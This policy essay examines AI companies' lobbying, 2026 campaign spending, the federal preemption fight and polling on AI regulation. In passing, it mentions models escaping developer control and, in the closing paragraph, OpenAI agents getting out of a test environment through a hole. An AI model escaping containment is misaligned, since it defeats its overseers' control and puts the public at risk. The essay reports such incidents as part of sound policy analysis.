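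Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews pointed to agenda-setting, or influencing what officials think the problem is and which solutions they consider. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews and donations in only four. As an example of agenda-setting, companies had published their own safety policies, and some experts expected these to become the starting point for legislation. California and New York have since required large developers to publish safety frameworks much like the ones they already had. The practice may be sensible, but companies defined it before legislators required it.

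Most interviewees did not think that anyone had captured American AI policy, but there was very little policy to capture in early 2024. None of them worked for a company developing general-purpose models, so the sample leaves out the people best placed to explain what those companies wanted. The interviews also predate nearly all the campaign money.

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. They say this count does not measure how much capture occurs. They also treat the argument that regulation stifles innovation as a narrative used to justify capture. Some companies do use it that way, but the argument is sometimes true, and counting how often people make it can't show when it is true.

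### What each group wants

OpenAI thinks only the federal government should regulate AI, while Anthropic has supported stricter state laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz owns a large share of OpenAI and has invested billions of dollars in AI start-ups, so it would benefit from lighter rules for companies of any size.

Start-ups are exempt from the heaviest state duties, but a legislature can remove an exemption by lowering a threshold. Some start-ups have lobbied effectively. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned the French start-up Mistral, which sought an exemption from the EU AI Act with the help of Cédric O, a former government minister who had joined the company.

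Developers of open-weight models have the best reason to fear that rules will raise their costs, because they cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. A law requiring either, even one written only for safety, would be manageable for OpenAI but impossible for these developers to follow. But an exemption for open models would also benefit a large company that releases one. An expert told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to stretch the open-source exemption in the EU's law.

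Trade groups let a company oppose rules without doing so in its own name. Google is a member of CCIA, the group behind the $600 billion estimate. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, Broadband Breakfast reports, but he signed it. Two months later, the head of Google's AI laboratory called for mandatory testing of frontier models.

Safety organisations gain donations, jobs and influence when people worry about AI, and some depend on a developer's money. State officials want to keep their powers. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed an attempt by the Federal Communications Commission to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

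### Lobbying disclosures

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spend and which subjects they raise. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter, while Meta spent $5.1 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, a record for each.

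Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) takes its headline figure of $7.5 million from a watchdog group, but the three companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Nvidia's figure is not strictly comparable with the other two because it uses a different accounting method.

Anthropic spent $5.64 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 and OpenAI spent $3.75 million, based on adding third-quarter spending to the first-half totals in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). These are small sums for such companies. Apple spent $3.1 million in the third quarter alone, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter.

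A lobbying filing shows which subjects a company discussed but not which side it took. OpenAI's filing lists AI safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information. A company would list AI safety oversight whether it wanted stronger oversight or none. Some campaigners add up every AI company's spending and call it money against regulation, but this assumes that all the companies oppose regulation, which the filings don't show.

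### The 2026 midterms

Campaign money is easier to interpret than lobbying spending, and there is far more of it. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Most of the publicly known money went to two rival networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates.

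Leading the Future, which wants a single national standard for AI, received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, and about $100 million tied to Andreessen Horowitz. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* found in election records that Public First, which wants stricter oversight, raised $80 million through its main group, half of it from Anthropic. Some of Public First's other donors are anonymous. OpenAI and Anthropic both say the groups are independent of them. Meta separately announced $65 million for state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

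The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where each party chooses its candidates. Of that, $21.3 million went into one race in New York City, to support or oppose Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act. These figures come from The Intercept's analysis of election filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Bores lost in June, and nobody can say whether he would have won without the advertisements. He thinks the spending drew attention to AI as an issue.

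The millions of dollars spent against Bores may deter legislators in other states from introducing similar bills, even if the spending doesn't change the election result. No voting record or spending report would show this effect. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, says intimidation was the purpose.

In the general election, the networks were much more cautious. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to closely contested races by late October, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank. Most of its riskier choices lost. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported that American Mission, its group for supporting Republicans, spent over $2 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost with 46.5% of the vote. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign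 against regulation, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

That reading goes too far. Democrats won large majorities in both houses, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Leading the Future's advertisements also tended to discuss jobs and immigration instead of AI, so voters were often not choosing between positions on AI. It copied this strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. Dozens of the candidates it supported also won. Spending on a safe candidate doesn't change who wins, but it may make that candidate more willing to listen to the donor later.

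### The fight over preemption

Federal preemption of state AI laws is a good test of the industry's influence because the industry's main trade groups have wanted it badly and the White House has supported them.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | Makes states stop regulating AI or lose certain grants | Senate removed it, 99 to 1, on 1 July 2025 |
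| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Federal lawsuits; loss of some broadband money | In force, but the states are resisting |
| 4 June 2026 | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft | Freezes laws on how developers build models for three years | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bars new state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | In committee |
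| 19 November 2026 | Rewrite of the FRONTIER Act | Overrides only weaker state laws | Outline published, but not the full text |

Large technology companies led the push for the moratorium, according to *Trump Is Big Tech's Personal Lobbyist* (Dayen, 2025). *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic lobbied against it, which irritated White House officials. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, forced the vote that removed the moratorium.

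Stigler's reasoning helps to explain the 99–1 defeat, even though the result seems to conflict with the idea that a compact industry usually gets its way. The industry's opponents were organised too. Governors and attorneys general have staff, access to Congress and powers to defend. The proposal also became widely known, and industries do best when few people are paying attention.

Later events fit the theory better. Three weeks after the vote, the White House published a plan that told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding grants. The December order then set up the task force to sue states and barred those with "onerous" AI laws from part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. The industry regained some of what it had lost through grant conditions, which far fewer people follow than a Senate vote. But an order cannot repeal a state law, and the laws in California,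 New York and Illinois still stand.

#### A trade instead of a ban

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the June 2026 draft. It would preempt state rules on how developers build AI but let states regulate how people use it. In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. They could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under California's law. The draft would also give the Commerce Department's testing centre $300 million over three years, ten times its present budget.

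Leading the Future had backed Obernolte in his primary weeks earlier, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. The donation was probably not the reason for the bill. Obernolte already supported national rules, which is why the group chose him, and the bill's audits and daily fines go well beyond what the group's donors had asked for.

The FRONTIER Act took over the draft's safety rules in July. Trahan's office said the act would "federalize" the three state frontier laws, replacing them with national duties (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's rewrite after the elections uses floor preemption, which overrides only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not agreed to the rewrite and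 that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so she will need fewer Republican votes.

The change matters a lot to both sides. Suppose the federal law required developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Either version would override California's 15-day deadline. If another state later demanded reports within 24 hours, the July bill would block that rule, but the November rewrite would let it stand, and a company selling nationwide would have to meet it. Floor preemption removes state rules weaker than the federal one but does not give the industry what it most wanted, a limit on how strict the rules can become.

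Supporters of preemption have pursued it for 18 months and are less likely to get it now than when they started. They have also avoided a federal safety law so far. Congress fails to pass most bills, with or without lobbying, so its inaction on AI is weak evidence of capture.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. It would require developers to test their frontier models, publish the findings and undergo regular assessments by independent evaluators. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

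Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could stop a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure and incident reports, which are central to all three state laws, and on outside audits, which Illinois will require from 2028.

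The bill angered safety advocates. TheZvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic of using the last weeks of a Republican Congress to override important state laws in return for transparency with little enforcement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which gives officials more power to write rules and to shut down a model in an emergency. By contrast, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, attacked the bill's lower threshold for frontier models, which he said could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, as *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026) reports.

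Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's best models off the market with a letter that gave no reasons. Under the draft, it would have needed a judge's order. Anthropic would gain from that requirement, but so would any developer that a president disliked. Bullock therefore thinks someone who takes safety seriously could want the same limits, out of a reasonable concern about arbitrary power.

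The preemption terms are harder to defend. Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". A law that lets officials act only when catastrophe is imminent is not obviously strong enough to justify giving up Illinois's audits. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, replied that Anthropic wanted narrow preemption and would revise the wording. He also said, in a statement TheZvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that some members of Congress will not vote for a safety law without preemption. That may be true, but there will be fewer such members after the elections.

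### A referee paid by the players

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, instead proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices stockbrokers under government supervision. The body would test frontier models before release and could slow the whole industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Testing would be voluntary at first and mandatory later, and the industry would pay for it.

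Models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. This only partly answers the charge of regulatory capture, although The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* suggests that it avoids the charge. The body would decide which models count as frontier models by their scores on a set of tests, so a start-up would lose its exemption once its model became good enough to compete with Google's. The model might also become dangerous at that point, so the rule makes sense for safety, and it would catch the efficient models that a compute threshold misses. But it would also raise a new competitor's costs just when the established companies had most reason to want that.

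Who controls the body matters more than the exemption. Industry funding could pay for experts and computing power that a public agency can't afford, but it could also make the body reluctant to fail a large contributor's model. The Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* reports that Hassabis would put independent experts and open-source representatives on the board. They would be a stronger safeguard if the companies had no say in appointing them and could not withhold fees from the body.

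### The request for an antitrust waiver

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or output. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow waiver so that rival laboratories could discuss limits on the pace of AI development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

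Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He has good reason to object to the combination. If the leading companies agreed to slow down but anyone could enter the market, newcomers would soon catch up. Customers would still get some of the benefits of competition if rules kept newcomers out but the leaders competed with each other. With both the agreement and the rules, the leaders could relax without losing business.

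Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the companies could already talk about safety without a waiver. Several current and former antitrust officials agree with him, citing a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

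But sharing a warning about an attack is very different from agreeing to delay a product. According to Mondaq, the 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which is what Amodei asked about. In the race models, such an agreement could make everyone safer, but the most profitable pace for the companies may not be the best one for the public. The government could set a common limit itself, or approve and publish the terms of a specific agreement. Either would give people outside the companies some control over how long the slowdown lasted.

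There is no sign yet of a barrier protecting established AI developers from new competitors. In August, Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). His warning is about what the companies might do if they were given a waiver, which they have not received.

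### What a motive can show

Almost everyone in this dispute has something to gain from their position, but that doesn't prove any of them wrong. A company that profits from saying its rival's product is dangerous may still be right. Motives matter most when outsiders cannot check a claim, such as a developer's claim about whether its next model needs outside testing. In those cases, a position is better evidence of sincerity if it would cost its holder money than if it would be profitable.

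Anthropic's $40 million and the Brockmans' $25 million show how much the donors want a result, but not why they want it. To show that they aren't acting out of self-interest, donors would have to support a policy that would leave them worse off if it were adopted.

| Position | What its holder would gain | What it would cost its holder |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic opposes the 2025 moratorium | Less careful rivals would have to spend more on safety | State duties on Anthropic itself; anger at the White House |
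| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Protection from sudden bans; fewer state rules | Compulsory testing and assessments |
| Leading the Future's donors want one national standard | Fewer rules for companies they own | Very little |
| Hassabis wants an industry-funded standards body | Influence over the tests; relief from the race | Fees and possible delays to Google's models |
| Cohere opposes the antitrust waiver | Larger rivals could not coordinate | Very little |
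| State officials oppose preemption | They keep their powers | Possible loss of federal broadband money |

Anthropic's stand in 2025 does better on this test than its draft bill. Fighting the moratorium left the company subject to state laws and annoyed an administration with a lot of power over it. But the laws place very little burden on a careful developer, and a reputation for safety helps Anthropic attract staff and customers. Its six-week training delay is stronger evidence because rivals kept working. Some individuals have given up more, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

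Brockman's donations are some evidence against the moat theory. His company, OpenAI, would be among those protected if safety rules kept competitors out, yet he paid for a campaign against the state laws. He evidently does not expect those laws to benefit OpenAI overall. He might feel differently about a federal licence, which would be harder for a newcomer to obtain. The New York Times reported that in September he backed out of giving the network another $25 million, but a donor can do that for many reasons.

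The test is unfair to critics of regulation. Lighter rules save money for nearly every company that asks for them, so the test can't distinguish an executive who sincerely opposes a bad law from one who cynically opposes a good one. Supporters have more chances to prove their sincerity because they are asking for burdens. Coxon's resignation shows that he believes what he says about the danger, but a sincere person can still overestimate a risk or favour a rule that would not reduce it.

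## Surveys of the public, small firms and AI workers

Donors and lobbyists are a tiny share of the people AI rules affect. Many polls of other Americans have found mostly support for caution, though the strength of that support depends on the alternative offered.

### Is AI moving too fast?

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

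Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* included a similar question with a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. Even so, 63% said "too quickly", while 19% chose the right pace and 2% "too slowly". The two polls were months apart, but the comparison suggests that people without a firm view mostly choose the milder answers when they have to pick one.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random. It excludes opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. In Pew's June survey, 52% were more concerned than excited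 about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

Roser also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". He reasonably concludes that most Americans believe the risk exists, but almost half of the 73% were only "somewhat" concerned, and a person can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely.

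The polls agree much less about particular groups. The October poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. In June the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported the reverse, with concern rising from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. The institute, which favours stronger oversight, used an opt-in panel. It also called partisan differences "negligible", whereas in October about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. A single poll is therefore not enough to support claims about what young people or Republicans want from AI policy.

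Asking people about the speed of AI development also doesn't measure their support for a law. For example, a truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed worries mainly that self-driving trucks will take his job, and no frontier safety statute would help him with that.

### Safety against speed

Some pollsters have made people choose between caution and something else they might want. Vigers and Lall report one such question from Gallup in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Fox News asked registered voters other versions in *Voters say go slow on AI development* and in a later poll that Balara (2026) describes in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*.

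| Poll | Cautious option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Balara, May 2026 | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80% to 19% |
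| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Required government review of the most capable models | Voluntary review | 65% to 22% |

These large majorities weaken any claim that the public wants developers left alone. But few people will say they are against the public interest, and none of the questions specified what people would have to give up. Someone who accepts "more slowly" may be picturing a delay of a month, and might answer differently if a cancer drug were delayed by three years.

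In the AI Policy Institute's last two rows, support for oversight was 13 points lower when the alternative was voluntary review than when it was no regulation. Across eight versions of the question, support ranged from 59% to 78%.

Researchers at the University of Maryland took more care to present both sides, giving 1,202 adults arguments for and against regulation in the summer of 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025). Between 59% and 69% agreed that rules should not stifle innovation and that companies could deal with risks faster than government. Between 77% and 84% agreed that preventing harm was better than reacting to it. Even at the lowest of these figures, at least 36% must have agreed with both sides. After hearing the arguments, 78% supported government audits of AI systems already in use, with a duty to fix any problems.

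In a 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, the share of respondents who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, after they had considered the threat of China taking the lead, though half still preferred limits. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority of 2,702 voters surveyed in April 2026 would accept stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead to China. An earlier poll by the same firm found majority support for keeping that lead.

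In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, Americans wanted AI development to slow down but also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. Both can happen only if China slows down too, and the United States cannot bring that about by passing a law.

#### The 16% who would preempt state laws

The AI Policy Institute calls preemption the weakest proposal it tested, because only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI. Another 20% would let states make their own rules indefinitely, and 50% would let them do so until Congress passes a federal law.

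The institute adds the 50% to the 20% and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. A supporter of a federal law could just as reasonably add the 50% to the 16% and conclude that 66% would accept national rules replacing state ones. Like the Senate in 2025, the middle group rejects a ban on state laws that puts nothing in their place. Its answer does not show whether it thinks a federal law should override stricter state rules or only weaker ones.

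### Trust in the overseers

People who want AI overseen have little confidence in the government and companies likely to do it. In a Pew survey described in the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% distrust the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in 2023.

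People can doubt the government because they expect it to do too little, as well as because they oppose giving officials more power, which is how critics of regulation could read this result. Other answers suggest that the first reason is common. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that majorities across party lines in a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey said the government had not done enough to regulate AI. In an earlier Pew study cited by RCR Wireless, about six in ten adults and 56% of the AI experts surveyed worried more that regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far.

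Most voters want public officials to oversee AI but disagree about which ones. Fox reported in December 2025 that 28% of voters chose the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. The three government answers total 61%. The AI Policy Institute found almost the same split when it asked directly, with 62% for government-led safety standards and 24% for company-led ones.

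### What the exit polls measured

After the November midterms, Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI. They cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

That question combines two subjects, so a voter angry about a data centre's water use would give the same answer as one afraid of rogue agents. CBS News asked about data centres alone in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and also found that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Concern about data centres could therefore account for much of NBC's result.

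Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* cites an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. The election gave legislators a reason to act on data centres, but it is weak evidence of what voters think about safety frameworks or incident reports.

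### Small firms in Europe and America

ACT (The App Association), a trade group for small technology companies, commissioned the best-known survey of businesses. The polling firm TechnoMetrica questioned more than 1,000 small firms online in the EU, the UK and the US. Jones (2025) covered the results that October in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*.

Six in ten European and British firms reported delayed access to frontier models. Among those that build AI products, 58% said regulation had delayed a launch, and more than a third had removed or downgraded features to comply. ACT opposes European-style rules, including the Digital Markets Act, and a member it quotes complains about missing Apple features, not frontier models.

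The 60% could be consistent with GovAI's count, in which only about one model in ten reached the EU late or not at all, because a firm needs to have wanted only one of the late models to report a delay. As a baseline, 44% of American developers also blamed regulation for a late launch, 14 points below the European figure of 58%. European rules may have delayed some of those Americans when they tried to sell in Europe, which would make the baseline too high.

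#### The estimated losses

The App Association says delays cost the average European or British firm between $109,000 and $375,000 a year. Most of that is savings the firm missed because an AI model arrived late, and the calculation leaves out a step.

The estimate multiplies typical operating costs of $1.75 million by the share of firms that save money with AI (85%), the share facing delays (60%), the share of savings that depends on the delayed models (50%) and the share firms cannot recover by other means (70%). The result is 17.85% of operating costs, or about $312,000 for a year's delay and $78,000 for three months.

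The formula omits how much AI saves, which the survey put at a median of 8.9% of costs. It therefore treats AI as though it could eliminate a firm's entire operating costs. Including the 8.9% figure reduces the missed savings to between $7,000 and $28,000, and the total to between $38,000 and $90,000.

The rest of the total is lost revenue, and that estimate may also be too high. ACT says that 29% of the firms caught in delays lost clients, but then applies the 29% to all firms. It also assumes that losing clients cost those firms 5% to 10% of their revenue, without having asked them.

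#### Why fewer European firms use AI

In the same survey, 62% of American firms actively used AI, compared with 50% in the EU and UK. ACT, also known as the Association for Competitive Technology, has called regulation "the likely primary driver" of the gap, but the survey cannot show that because the two groups of firms may differ in other ways.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 80% of the larger small firms and 40% of the smallest use AI in both regions. If larger firms made up 55% of one region's sample and 25% of the other's, the survey would find 62% of firms using AI in the first region and 50% in the second. That 12-point gap matches ACT's, with no difference in regulation. The developers ACT surveyed differed at least in what they made, since 57% of the American ones made business tools such as AI assistants, compared with 41% of the European and British ones. American start-ups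 also have access to far more venture capital.

Pooling the EU with the UK also hides a difference between them, because the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In a Harris poll of chief executives of large companies, 26% in the UK and 59% in France had delayed an AI project because of unclear or changing rules, according to Data Centre Solutions' *UK CEOs push ahead with AI as European rivals struggle with regulation*. The software company Dataiku paid for the poll. Comparing similar firms in the two countries before and after the Act's duties began would provide much better evidence than ACT's.

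Firms' complaints about unclear rules are more convincing than their estimates of cost. Amazon's cloud business, which sells compliance tools, commissioned a survey in which 68% of European companies found the AI Act hard to interpret. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act challenges 68% of European businesses, AWS report finds* reports that those unsure of their duties expected to invest nearly 30% less in AI over the next year. They may not follow through, but their answer fits the wider research on uncertainty.

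### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US to support international tools for pacing automated AI research. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it after publication, according to Notebookcheck.

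*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), posted that day, includes a copy of the list with 1,134 names: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller companies. The total later passed 1,300. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dean Ball, who opposes licensing.

The statement asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown, which makes Ball's signature less surprising. Comments left by 70 signers show that people with very different views could accept that wording. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, fears every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the present pace is dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, calls deliberate pacing heavy-handed and says it may never be necessary. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed despite being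 "firmly opposed to regulatory capture", and Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation immediately.

The letter is good evidence that senior people who know the work well, not only outsiders who don't understand the technology, are concerned about the pace of AI research. It is not evidence that more than 1,100 employees support SB 53, the AI Act or any other existing rule.

The letter also doesn't show what the signatories' colleagues think, because it records only agreement. If 500 of a company's 5,000 employees signed (invented figures), the other 4,500 might disagree, not have seen the letter, think it pointless or fear for their jobs. The gap between 533 names from Anthropic and 62 from Meta could reflect differences in opinion, in staff numbers or in how widely the letter circulated at each company.

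Fear of an employer probably deterred fewer people from signing than usual, since some of the bosses had signed. Even so, 267 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Anthropic staff could have felt pressure to sign because their chief executive had. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen staff at each company would avoid most of these problems.

### Consent, burden and results

Public support matters most to the argument about unaccountable power, because a law is easier to defend when most of the people a developer affects want officials to have the powers the law grants. The polls show support for mandatory testing and audits in general, but they are weaker evidence of support for any particular statute, because none of these questions described California's penalties or the AI Office's power to withdraw a model.

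Firms' beliefs about a rule matter too, even when they are mistaken. A start-up may abandon a product because it wrongly thinks the AI Act forbids it, and its customers then lose as much as if the Act did. Regulators can use surveys of these beliefs to see where their guidance is failing, but they would need firms' accounts and launch dates to measure how much money and time a rule takes.

Opinion surveys are least useful for judging whether a rule makes anyone safer. The 78% who told the Maryland researchers they supported audits could not know whether an auditor would have noticed the hole in OpenAI's test environment before its agents got out. To find out, someone would have to send auditors into comparable test environments and count the faults they find.
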